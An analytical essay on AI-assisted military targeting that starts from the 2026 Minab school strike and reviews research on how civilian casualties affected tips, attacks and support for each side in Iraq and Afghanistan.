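On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iranian state media had reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT.

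The error began with a US Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound, though a wall had separated them for a decade. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The agency had classified the site as a naval facility. According to The New York Times (2026), the agency had paid less attention to the Iranian navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

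One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. Early on, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who held people responsible. It explained that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan,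 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report of the same findings, states that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, these staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job.

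These accounts are consistent with one another. The database already mislabeled the school as a naval base, and staff appear to have relied on the software to catch errors that an analyst would once have checked for. None of the accounts describes a model misidentifying the school from an image. The language model's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

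The official report might settle some of this. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported in mid-October that it had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest. CNN had reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review. An official told KEYT that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the State Department dismissed its report as not credible.

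Militaries made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the official US account, planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show where the embassy had moved.

A faster campaign can repeat mistakes caused by bad data more often. Lawfare argues that AI enables the bad results of bad data "at unprecedented speed and scale". Suppose that one database entry in a hundred is out of date. Without fresh checks, a force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit about one wrong site a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 would hit about ten. The faster force would need better checks to make no more mistakes than the slower one.

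### The errors that software could prevent

Minab also illustrates why some specialists think AI could save many civilians. A program that compared recent satellite images with the ones in the target file might have found the new walls and the football pitch. It could have checked every target on the list this way, faster than any team of analysts could.

Larry Lewis has made this case in the most detail. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which he wrote with Andrew Ilachinski for the US research organisation CNA, draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. It identifies recurring errors and considers how software might address each. If people walk into the target area after staff have estimated the collateral damage, a program monitoring the drone feed could warn the crew. If operators lose sight of a white car and start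 following a different one, a program could warn that the two might not match. Other programs could detect a red cross on a roof, or a change in a site since analysts last studied it.

Checking coordinates against a no-strike list could have prevented one of the best-known of these disasters. Militaries keep these lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the list, but the crew had taken off without receiving it. Shortly before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed the match. A computer can make that comparison in far less than a second, and equally reliably at any hour.

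A large part of the argument that AI targeting can reduce civilian deaths is that software doesn't tire, panic or want revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has long argued that machines could behave better than soldiers in war, points to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Those who reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report having mistreated civilians. Speaking about Lavender, an Israeli officer told +972 and Local Call that a statistical mechanism deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

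Faster targeting can also help civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make target vetting quicker and more accurate, giving commanders more assurance about collateral damage. It quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, on the early war in Afghanistan, when the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. Deptula said that restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and that people may have died later as a result. If so, those deaths are not recorded as casualties of slow targeting.

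Lewis and Ilachinski make a persuasive case for what software could do, but their work is much weaker evidence of its actual effects. They studied past incidents and identified tools that might have helped, but did not measure deaths before and after an armed force adopted them. Hindsight also makes a warning look more useful than it would have been at the time. Suppose that civilians are present but unnoticed in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. A program detects them in 40 of those 50 and raises false alarms in a fifth of the other 950, or 190 strikes. Staff would receive 230 warnings, and only about one in six would be right. Commanders who paused for every warning would save many lives, but a hurried staff might soon learn to ignore them.

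A no-strike check works only if the no-strike list is correct. If the list contained the same error as the targeting database, a check would not have ruled out the school in Minab as a target.

Anger can also affect targeting through the rules people set, which a system without emotions, such as Lavender, will still apply consistently. Officers set the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a target Lavender suggested, and they raised that number on 7 October, the day of the attack.

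Most of these weaknesses are matters of choice. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm with AI and lacks only the institutional commitment. According to a resolution to impeach Hegseth, quoted by Crust News, he had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the strike on Minab.

### Safer strikes, and more of them

Even a tool that worked as Lewis hopes could increase civilian deaths if commanders used the time it saved to strike more often. Strikes in Somalia rose 2.4-fold, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent, from 0.39 to 0.16, to keep the total at 25. A tenfold increase in strikes would require a fall of 90 per cent.

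Better identification may not achieve such reductions by itself. Suppose half of all civilian deaths happen because someone mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and the other half because civilians are near a genuine target. Perfect identification would prevent only the first half. If the number of strikes then doubled, total deaths would return to their original level. Reducing the second half requires smaller weapons, better timing or a lower limit on civilian casualties, all of which commanders decide.

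AI targeting could lower total civilian deaths if the extra strikes replace more harmful attacks or shorten the war. An army that can find fighters one at a time may not need to shell a whole district, and a faster campaign may end sooner. At 0.5 deaths per strike, 300 strikes a month for two months would kill 300 civilians, while 100 strikes a month for a year would kill 600. Monthly counts of harm would not show this reduction. But it depends on the extra strikes shortening the war, and in Somalia they did not. US forces were still carrying out strikes there in 2023, more than five years after Maven arrived.

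## How civilian deaths change what people tell each side

Extra civilian deaths from faster targeting can hurt an army's cause only if people respond to them. In a counterinsurgency, that response may be as small as a shopkeeper deciding not to phone in a tip about insurgents. Social scientists have a formal theory of that decision and have used declassified US records to test parts of it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

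### A model of who informs

In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) describe an insurgency as a game with three players. Rebels want to hurt the government by attacking its forces, and the government wants to limit the damage. The local community cares about how it will live under whichever side controls the area. The theory applies only where some civilians know what the insurgents are doing and the government is strong enough to act on what those civilians tell it. Both conditions held in Iraq. In 2006 a Shia sheikh in Tal Afar told Sunni colleagues on the city council, "Some of you know who they are."

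The game has four steps:

1. Chance sets how strongly the community leans towards the rebels, a number *n* that only the community knows.
2. The government chooses a level of services, *g*, such as courts, clinics and policing, and a level of military effort, *m*. At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence, *v*, to attempt.
3. The community sees these choices and decides how much information, *i*, to share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
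4. One side ends up in control of the area. The government's chance of control, *p*, is *h(m)* × *i*, where *h(m)* rises from 0 towards 1 as military effort grows.

The last step multiplies by *i*, so if the community shares nothing, *i* is zero and no amount of force can give the government control.

Under government control, the community gains *g* − *n*, because it enjoys the services (*g*) but dislikes being governed by the side it leans against (*n*). Under rebel control, it loses *v*, because crossfire hurts civilians even when the rebels are aiming at soldiers. It therefore informs when *g* − *n* > −*v*, or *n* < *g* + *v*. Berman and colleagues call the point of indifference, *n* = *g* + *v*, the noncooperation constraint. The community stays silent if the rebels keep their violence low enough, but they don't know exactly where the limit is, so every additional attack raises the risk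 that someone will inform.

In this basic version, only rebel violence hurts civilians, and Berman and colleagues leave harm from government operations to an appendix. A simple way to add it is to let *k* stand for the harm people expect from government forces if the government is in control. The community then informs only when *n* < *g* + *v* − *k*, so each unit of expected harm cancels one unit of services.

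Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), suggest that a civilian death may change what people expect from the side that caused it. Civilians may learn how little a future government backed by that side would value their lives, or how dangerous its troops are in their own street. They may also want revenge, and keeping quiet is an easy way to take it.

Suppose that *n* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, *g* is 3, *v* is 2 and *h(m)* is 0.6. Without government harm, the community informs if *n* is below 5, so the chance of informing is 50 per cent and the government's chance of control is 30 per cent. If *k* is 1, those chances fall to 40 per cent and 24 per cent. In the basic model, attacks succeed only where rebels are in control, so an attempted attack's chance of success rises from 70 per cent to 76 per cent.

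The rebels will also attempt more. They increase *v* until the extra damage they expect no longer covers the extra cost:

*A′(v)*(1 − *p*) − *A(v)* *f* *h(m)* = *B′(v)*

Here *A(v)* is the damage that violence does to the government, *B(v)* is its cost to the rebels, and a prime marks the increase from a little more violence. *f*, which is one tenth in the example, is how much each unit of violence raises the chance that the community informs. Government harm lowers *p* and changes nothing else in the equation, so the left side rises and more violence becomes worthwhile for the rebels. The theory's main prediction is therefore that harm by the government brings fewer tips and then more attacks. This prediction assumes that the government does not react. If the government can add services or troops, the net effect on attacks is ambiguous unless one side is already at the limit of its capacity.

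The same multiplication offers a way to judge a new targeting system. In the example, civilian harm reduced the chance of informing by a fifth. To keep its 30 per cent chance of control, the government would need a system that raised *h(m)* by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.75. A smaller increase would leave the government with a lower chance of control, however many targets the system hit.

### Attacks after civilian deaths in Iraq

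Tips were secret when Condra and Shapiro began their work, so they tested the theory by looking for the increase in attacks that a loss of tips should cause. They tracked each of Iraq's 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. Their attack data came from the US-led Coalition's "significant activity" reports, or SIGACTs, which recorded individual violent events. They excluded attacks aimed at civilians or rival insurgents, which left 168,730 attacks.

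Violent districts have more of everything, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of civilian deaths. The study therefore relied on the randomness of weapons, since whether a stray round kills anyone depends on who happens to be in its path. The number of attacks in a district one week had a correlation of 0.95 with the number the next. For civilians killed by the Coalition, the correlation was only 0.04, which suggests that chance played a much larger part in those deaths.

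Their equation compares changes, not levels:

*a*(*i*,*t*) − *a*(*i*,*t*−1) = α[*c*(*i*,*t*−1) − *c*(*i*,*t*−2)] + β[*r*(*i*,*t*−1) − *r*(*i*,*t*−2)] + γ*x*(*i*,*t*) + *S*(*s*,*h*) + ε(*i*,*t*)

The left side is the change in attacks per 100,000 people in district *i* from last week to this week. On the right, *c* is the number of civilians the Coalition killed and *r* is the number of civilians insurgents killed while attacking military or government targets, each as a change over the week before. The other terms account for population density and unemployment (*x*), the average trend in each sectarian group of districts in each half-year (*S*), and everything unexplained (ε). Taking differences removes whatever stays constant about a district, such as long-standing hostility to foreign troops.

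Condra and Shapiro found that α is positive (0.0027) and β negative (−0.0168), as the theory predicts. Both estimates are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the first is tiny. The average district had 277,238 residents, so one death caused by the Coalition predicts 0.0027 × 2.77, or about 0.0075, more attacks in the following week. At that rate, about 134 deaths predict one additional attack, in districts that averaged about six a week.

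The table converts their main estimates the same way, using a district of 277,238 people throughout. The urban and rural figures come from their supplement, *Online Supporting Evidence for "Who Takes the Blame"*.

| Who killed the civilians, and where | Change in next week's attacks per death | Deaths per attack added or avoided | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, all districts | +0.0075 | 134 | Yes |
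| Coalition, mixed districts | +0.0076 | 131 | Yes |
| Coalition, Sunni districts | +0.073 | 14 | No |
| Coalition, more urban districts | +0.0097 | 103 | Yes |
| Coalition, more rural districts | −0.13 | 8 | No |
| Coalition, all districts, by matching | +0.44 | 2 | Yes |
| Insurgents, all districts | −0.047 | 21 | Yes |

The row for matching comes from a second method. Condra and Shapiro grouped district-weeks with similar recent histories of attacks, compared weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths within each group, and averaged the results. They estimated 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people for each death the Coalition caused, about 60 times the regression estimate. The median incident killed two people, so it would lead to nearly one extra attack the next week, and the effect lasted two to five weeks.

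The two estimates differ by a factor of about 60, which matters a great deal in practice. Suppose faster targeting kills 50 more civilians a month in an average district, a few at a time. The regression predicts less than half an extra attack in the following weeks. The matching estimate predicts about 22, in a district that would otherwise have had about 27 attacks that month. If the regression is right, almost any military gain would outweigh the lost tips, but if the matching estimate is right, the extra strikes might well be counterproductive.

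Condra and Shapiro note that the two methods use different samples, but one extreme week may also help explain why the estimates differ. According to the supplement, the Coalition killed 655 civilians in one district in one week. Its summary figures imply that this entry accounts for more than half of all the variation in Coalition killings. An ordinary regression gives such a week enormous influence, and no district could plausibly suffer hundreds of extra attacks the following week. Matching confines the week to one group, or drops it if no other week resembles it. If that week explains the difference, the larger estimate is the better guide to ordinary incidents.

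Condra and Shapiro also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Next week's deaths cannot cause this week's attacks, so they should not predict them. When the researchers added future Coalition killings to the equation, the coefficient was 0.0002, with a margin of error several times as large. Troops who expect trouble may also use more force beforehand, so deaths could precede attacks without causing them. The researchers checked for this and found some sign of it for Coalition killings, though the evidence weakened when they dropped 693 district-weeks that had no close match.

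In the regressions, the Coalition result is also more fragile than the insurgent one. It loses statistical significance if larger districts count for more, if the equation uses the logarithm of deaths, or if it allows for attacks in neighbouring districts. When Condra and Shapiro split the war into periods, the effect was clearly positive only in 2004–05. In the main regression, insurgents paid about six times as much as the Coalition for each civilian they killed. Matching reverses the order. The insurgent effect stays about the same size, at 0.019 fewer attacks per 100,000 people for each death, but is no longer statistically significant, and the Coalition effect is about eight times as large. (The article's text credits an average insurgent-caused incident in a mixed district with 3.6 fewer attacks, but the coefficients imply about 0.4, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

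### Mixed districts, towns and villages

Condra and Shapiro write in the body of the article that the national result is driven by mixed districts, where no sect or ethnic group made up more than 66 per cent of the population. The coefficient in these districts was 0.00275 and significant. The article's abstract wrongly reports that there was no reaction against the Coalition there.

The paper gives two reasons why mixed areas should react most. More people there are undecided, so a death can change their behaviour. Several militias also compete there, so none can easily frighten everyone into silence. But the evidence does not show that Sunni districts reacted less than mixed ones. The Sunni coefficient was about ten times as large as the mixed one, though much less certain, and in the matching results it was larger and significant. The matching table is little use for mixed districts because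 it repeats the national estimates and their margins to the last digit, probably through a copying error.

The difference between town and country is sharper. In districts where more than 48.5 per cent of people lived in towns, each Coalition killing predicted more attacks. In more rural districts, each killing predicted 0.046 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Condra and Shapiro argue that in a town more people can see what insurgents are doing, and insurgents have more trouble working out who informed on them. That would explain a weak effect in the countryside, but not a reversed one. Fear might explain the reversal. Condra and Shapiro cite Jason Lyall's finding that random Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages reduced insurgent activity there. Whatever the reason, an army could not safely apply the urban result to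 a rural war.

Condra and Shapiro could not count tips, so they looked at which kinds of attack followed civilian deaths. Coalition killings of civilians predicted more gunfights and roadside bombs, which neighbours can often see insurgents preparing, but fewer mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away. This pattern fits civilians sharing less information. Condra and Shapiro doubt that public anger drove the attacks, because insurgents were probably already attacking as often as they could. However, a study of Afghanistan has found signs of revenge. Newer research also finds that airstrikes provoke attacks whether or not they harm civilians, which lost tips could not easily explain.

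### What callers told the Iraqi tip lines

Direct evidence came when the US military released figures on the tips themselves. The Coalition had opened a national hotline in January 2005, modelled on one the British Army ran in Northern Ireland during the Troubles. It advertised the number, 130, on billboards, television and cigarette lighters. Insurgents defaced the billboards and tied up the lines with prank calls. According to an internal US document, three calls in four were harassment or death threats.

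Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used the weekly number of tips in 13 provinces between June 2007 and July 2008. They used software to read the numbers off graphs in military briefing slides. The slides counted only tips that operators had classed as useful, so the prank calls do not distort the results. As in the earlier study, Shaver and Shapiro related each week's change in tips to the previous week's change in civilian deaths.

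The figures that other writers often repeat come from Shaver and Shapiro's 2016 draft of the article. There, each civilian death the Coalition caused predicted about 0.8 fewer tips in the following week, and each one insurgents caused predicted about 0.5 more. The published estimates are smaller:

| Each additional civilian death caused by | 2016 draft | 2021 article, unweighted | 2021 article, weighted |
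|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition forces | 0.8 fewer tips | Not significant | 0.64 fewer tips |
| Insurgents | 0.5 more tips | 0.2 more tips | 0.24 more tips |

The effect of Coalition killings is now statistically significant only in the weighted regressions. In the draft, weighting gave populous provinces more influence, so the loss of tips may have been greatest there, or just easier to detect. Oddly, weighting made the Coalition effect disappear in the study of attacks. The evidence for a Coalition effect is therefore not yet secure, even if both studies point in the direction the theory predicts.

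Shaver and Shapiro expected people to react more strongly to harm by the Coalition than to harm by insurgents, because starting to inform is more dangerous than stopping. Most Iraqis never informed, so nobody would notice one more person keeping quiet. Insurgents checked the call records on people's phones at improvised checkpoints, and an informer they caught could expect torture and death. A person therefore needs a stronger reason to start informing than to stop. The weighted estimates fit this expectation, but the attack data give mixed results. Killings by insurgents had the larger effect per death in the main regression, while killings by the Coalition had the larger effect in the matching estimates.

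People who had fought on both sides described the same reaction. Victor Corpus was a communist rebel in the Philippines before becoming a general in the army that fought the rebels. He told a colleague of Shaver and Shapiro that if soldiers accidentally bombed a village and killed a child, "the whole village will become your enemy". The estimates from Iraq suggest a much milder reaction. In the median week in which insurgents killed civilians, they killed four, and for that number the estimates predict about one additional tip across a whole province. By the draft's figures, a province received 24 useful tips in a median week but 212 on average, because some weeks brought thousands. One more tip is about 4 per cent of the median and half a per cent of the average.

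A count of tips may understate what was lost, because tips differ so much in value. One led Coalition forces to a bomb factory in western Iraq stocked with chlorine and barrels of nitric acid. Losing 0.64 of a tip is serious if the lost calls would have revealed a factory like that, but hardly matters if they would have passed on rumours. Shaver and Shapiro could not separate valuable tips from the rest, because provinces did not classify useful tips consistently.

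In 11 of the draft's 12 placebo results, future deaths had no significant relation to current tips. The exception was future Coalition killings in one version of the equation, where the false effect (0.64 fewer tips) was almost as large as the real one, but it shrank to 0.11 in the fullest version. Another weakness is that provinces are large, with a median population of about a million, so an incident in one town and a tip from another would count as cause and effect.

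### From tips to cleared bombs in Afghanistan

A lost tip hurts the army only if the army would have used it. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) examines how civilian harm affected tips in Afghanistan and how tips affected military results. It uses declassified records for 398 districts between 2006 and 2014, including 97,006 reports from hotline callers, people who approached troops, and regular sources. The unit of analysis is again one district in one week. The study controls for permanent differences between districts, events that affected the whole country, and fighting in the previous four weeks.

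Wright and colleagues found that when insurgents injured or killed civilians while attacking troops, tips to the government rose the following week. An average district of about 63,700 people produced roughly one tip every two weeks, and a one-standard-deviation increase in harm raised that rate by 12 per cent. There was about one extra tip for every five or six incidents (a coefficient of 0.183). The paper's introduction calls the increase fourfold, but its results don't support that. The true response may be larger, because the records include only harm that government forces were present to see.

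Whether people know whom to blame seems to affect whether they give tips. Tips rose after roadside bombs hurt civilians, but not after mortars and rockets did. People can usually tell who buried a bomb in their road, but they may never see who fired a mortar. When only one side has aircraft, airstrikes should be among the easiest kinds of harm to attribute, which makes it harder for the government to escape blame for its own strikes.

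Tips also predicted better results for the government a week later. A typical rise in tips about roadside bombs was followed by a 10.7 per cent increase in bombs found and cleared. Wright and colleagues report one additional bomb for every 12 such tips, but their coefficient of 0.041 implies one for about every 24. The same tips predicted more discoveries of weapons caches, and tips of all kinds predicted more raids and arrests. Tips were not randomised, so some of the link may reflect periods when troops were talking to more people and patrolling more. Wright and colleagues control for past violence but acknowledge that they could not observe every change in how the two sides behaved.

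The combined effect of the two steps is small over a week. If each incident in which insurgents harm civilians brings 0.183 tips, and each tip brings 0.013 more detentions, the army detains one additional insurgent for about every 420 incidents. A single detention can still matter, and tips may stay useful for longer than a week. But these estimates give no reason to expect that one strike or insurgent bomb that harms civilians will usually greatly change conditions in a district.

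The tip records show that Afghans did respond when insurgents harmed civilians, which changes an earlier view. In 2012 Condra and Shapiro thought that Afghan civilians either did not or could not punish insurgents as Iraqis did, because attacks in Afghanistan did not fall after insurgents harmed civilians. The Afghan response may have been too weak to show up in the number of attacks.

Wright and colleagues describe their work as evidence for the full causal chain, but it covers only harm by insurgents. International forces kept some records of civilians harmed by foreign and Afghan government forces. Wright and colleagues tried for several years to obtain these records, but the military did not release them in usable form. The public versions cover only some years and give monthly totals for whole regions. The study therefore does not test the theory for harm by foreign and government forces,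 which is the harm that matters for an army deciding how to use a targeting system.

For a survey in 2013 and 2014, interviewers asked 86,524 Afghans whether each side did enough to avoid harming civilians, and how likely they would be to report a roadside bomb. About 45 per cent said "very likely". Among otherwise similar people, those who thought the government was too careless were about 9 percentage points less likely to give that answer, and those who thought the insurgents were too careless were 11 points more likely. The two attitudes mattered about equally. But someone who already dislikes the government may both judge it careless and refuse to help it, whatever its forces have done. People also gave these answers at no risk to themselves, and the survey did not record whether they actually reported bombs.

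## Revenge, recruitment and compensation

When civilians withhold tips, existing insurgents are freer to attack. Civilian deaths can also bring insurgents new recruits, which is why the US manual warns that killing five insurgents may lead fifty more to join. Recruits take time to join, train and find weapons, so this effect should build more slowly than a drop in calls to a tip hotline.

### Who reacts, where and when

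Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint shoot a farmer who failed to stop his car, and his brother joins the local insurgents to avenge him. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, call this the revenge effect. They expect it to stay close to the place of the death, where the victim's family and friends live. A student two provinces away who never met the farmer may also join after hearing about the shooting in a sermon. This is recruitment, which the revised version of their paper calls propaganda. The soldiers may also lose legitimacy with a shopkeeper who saw the shooting, if he decides that they don't care whom they kill and no longer deserve any help, even if he doesn't join the insurgents.

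| | Who reacts | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | The victims' relatives, friends and neighbours | The district where the harm happened | Perhaps at once, then building over months as people join |
| Recruitment | Anyone who hears of the harm and identifies with the victims | Other districts as well | Over months |
| Loss of legitimacy | Anyone who thinks the force's conduct or cause unjust, harmed or not | Wherever people can see or hear how the force fights | As long as the opinion lasts, with or without new attacks |

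The damage a strike does to insurgents can hide all of these effects. Commanders accept more risk to civilians when the target is valuable, so the strikes that kill civilians may also be the ones that hurt the insurgents most. Insurgent attacks might then fall for a week or two after civilian deaths, until the insurgents replace the people and weapons they lost.

### Afghan districts after civilian casualties

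Condra and colleagues tested these predictions on data from the war in Afghanistan between January 2009 and March 2010. Their casualty figures came from the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition. ISAF units involved in an incident that hurt civilians reported it by radio within four hours and in more detail within a day. A tracking cell at headquarters reviewed the reports and checked them against press coverage.

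The cell recorded 4,077 civilians killed or wounded. Insurgents caused more than 86 per cent of these casualties, so the findings about ISAF rest on fewer than 600 people. Airstrikes accounted for only about 6 per cent of the harm ISAF caused, well behind shelling, gunfire and road accidents. The study is therefore better evidence about troops on the ground than about the planned strikes that targeting software recommends. The records also leave out harm that no unit noticed, and units are most likely to miss harm from airstrikes.

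The researchers used the same kind of matching as the Iraqi study, grouping fortnights by recent violence, quarter of the year and ethnic make-up. The matched districts had similar levels of attacks before the civilian casualties. After ISAF caused casualties, attacks rose relative to the matched districts, and the gap was widest 14 weeks later. A team that stopped assessing a strike after a month would have missed the peak. Casualties caused by insurgents had no detectable effect on later attacks.

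This method dropped about one in six of the fortnights with casualties because there was nothing comparable to set against them. A second method, regression, used more of the data but gave weaker support. ISAF casualties predicted more roadside bombs over the following two months, but not more attacks of all kinds. Condra and colleagues prefer the result for bombs because insurgents alone decide to plant them, whereas a gunfight may begin with an ISAF raid. That preference is sensible, but the two methods still agree less closely than the paper suggests. The regressions also appear to use 81 fortnights for each of 384 districts, while 15 months contain only about 33. They presumably include earlier periods, for which the tracking cell's records were incomplete.

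### Six attacks, one attack or fewer

The paper's two versions give different estimates of the effect. The original, dated July 2010, reports that a typical ISAF incident, with two civilian casualties, led to six additional attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. The October 2010 revision lowers the estimate to one additional attack, although its introduction still gives six.

| Source of the figure | Extra attacks in six weeks after a typical incident | Peak of the effect |
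|---|---|---|
| July 2010 version | 6 | 16 weeks |
| October 2010 version, abstract, results and conclusion | 1 | 14 weeks |
| October 2010 version, introduction | 6 | Not given |
| Calculated from the October coefficient | 0.06 to 0.18 | Not applicable |

Both versions use the same coefficient, 0.03, but in different units. In July, each civilian casualty predicted 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 residents. In an average district of 83,000 residents, two casualties would predict 0.03 × 83 × 2, or about five more attacks, close to the published six. In October, each casualty *per 1,000 residents* predicted 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 residents. Population cancels out, so two casualties predict only 0.06 more attacks, or 0.18 if the coefficient describes the average fortnight rather than the whole six weeks.

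Neither calculation gives the one attack that the revised abstract reports. The regression provides a rough check. According to both versions of the paper, it shows that ten casualties lead to about one more roadside bomb attack in two months, or 0.2 attacks for a typical incident, which is close to the 0.18. The most consistent reading of the revised paper is therefore one extra attack for every five or six incidents.

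An average district had about seven attacks every six weeks. Six more attacks would nearly double that number, one more would raise it by 14 per cent, and 0.18 more by less than 3 per cent. An army could easily justify a strike on a bomb-making cell if it led to 0.18 more attacks, but perhaps not if it led to six. Anyone who cites the study for "six attacks" is using a figure that its authors reduced within three months.

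### Evidence for revenge over recruitment

Condra and colleagues conclude that the Afghan pattern was revenge, partly because the effect was slow, which fits people joining the insurgency better than a sudden loss of tips. When ISAF hurt civilians in one district, attacks in neighbouring districts did not clearly increase. The effect also appeared almost entirely in areas where Pashtuns, the ethnic group that dominates the Taliban, made up much of the population. The paper cites Johnson and Mason's argument that the Pashtun social code obliges a dishonoured man to take revenge or become an outcast.

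The evidence against recruitment is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The regressions remove changes common to the whole country in a given month, so that a bad fighting season isn't mistaken for an effect of civilian deaths. But this also removes any anger that spread evenly across the country. If a notorious airstrike brought the Taliban ten recruits in every district, the regressions would show no effect. The study can rule out a large spillover from one district to the next, but not a national one, the kind that television and online video would be expected to produce.

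The ethnic result may also have a simpler explanation. Relative to population, ISAF killed about thirteen times as many civilians in Pashtun districts as in non-Pashtun ones, so there are too few cases outside Pashtun areas to estimate precisely whether people there reacted differently. Pashtuns who wanted revenge also had a strong local insurgency to join, while people in quiet northern areas might have wanted it just as much but found nobody to fight alongside.

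### Why Iraq looked different

When the same researchers applied the same fortnightly method to Iraq, they found no lasting rise in attacks after the Coalition killed civilians. If anything, their matched comparison suggested a long-run fall in attacks, though the matched districts differed before the deaths. The Iraqi reaction that Condra and Shapiro found in weekly data faded in less than four weeks.

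The revised paper explains the contrast with a model of how insurgents produce violence. A simplified version starts with the attacks that insurgents could mount with their fighters and equipment. It multiplies that number by the share that government forces fail to prevent, 1 − *f* × *i*, where *f* is the strength of those forces and *i* is the information people give them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the insurgents could mount 100 attacks and *i* is 0.5:

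| | Strong forces (*f* = 0.8) | Weak forces (*f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks at the start | 60 | 90 |
| After information falls to 0.4 | 68 | 92 |
| After recruits add 10 per cent to what insurgents could mount | 66 | 99 |

When a force has many troops, losing information from civilians hurts it more than a few extra insurgent recruits do, because it has the troops to act on that information. A force with few troops can make little use of information, so the number of fighters matters more. Iraq had far more troops relative to its population than Afghanistan, so the model is consistent with a brief reaction through lost tips in Iraq and a slow one through recruitment in Afghanistan.

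This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. The July version gave more weight to a different cause, the Taliban's centralised command, which the revision dropped. The Iraqi casualty figures also came mainly from press reports and counted only deaths, while the Afghan figures came from the military and included the wounded. With only two countries and several differences between them, nobody can tell which one mattered. For a new war, the model usefully suggests that an army relying on aircraft and few soldiers should worry more about the enemy gaining recruits than about losing tips from civilians.

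### Unequal blame in Afghan villages

If civilian harm leads to revenge and recruitment, people's opinions should change before their actions do. Those opinions are hard to survey in a war zone. Hanson notes in the research brief *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan* that civilians may not answer honestly, because the stranger asking could be working for either side.

In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) used an endorsement experiment to measure support for the Taliban and ISAF without asking about it directly. They ran it in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces. In such an experiment, interviewers ask some people, chosen at random, for their opinion of a policy such as prison reform. They ask others the same question but add that the Taliban, or ISAF, supports the policy. If 60 per cent of the first group approve, but only 45 per cent of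 those told that ISAF supports the policy, the 15-point drop measures hostility to ISAF, while no individual answer reveals which side a person supports.

People whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but people whom the Taliban had harmed did not become more supportive of ISAF. Attacks followed a similar pattern, rising after ISAF caused casualties but not falling after insurgents did.

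The experiment randomised the endorsements but not the harm. Villages that ISAF bombed may have been friendlier to the Taliban to begin with, which could be why ISAF was fighting there.

### Two battles for Mosul

People may judge an army by more than the damage it does to them. Krick, Petkun and Revkin (2025), in *Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy*, studied this in Mosul, Iraq. Government forces and a US-led coalition retook the city from Islamic State in 2016 and 2017. The Tigris divides the city, and the army fought for each half separately and in very different ways.

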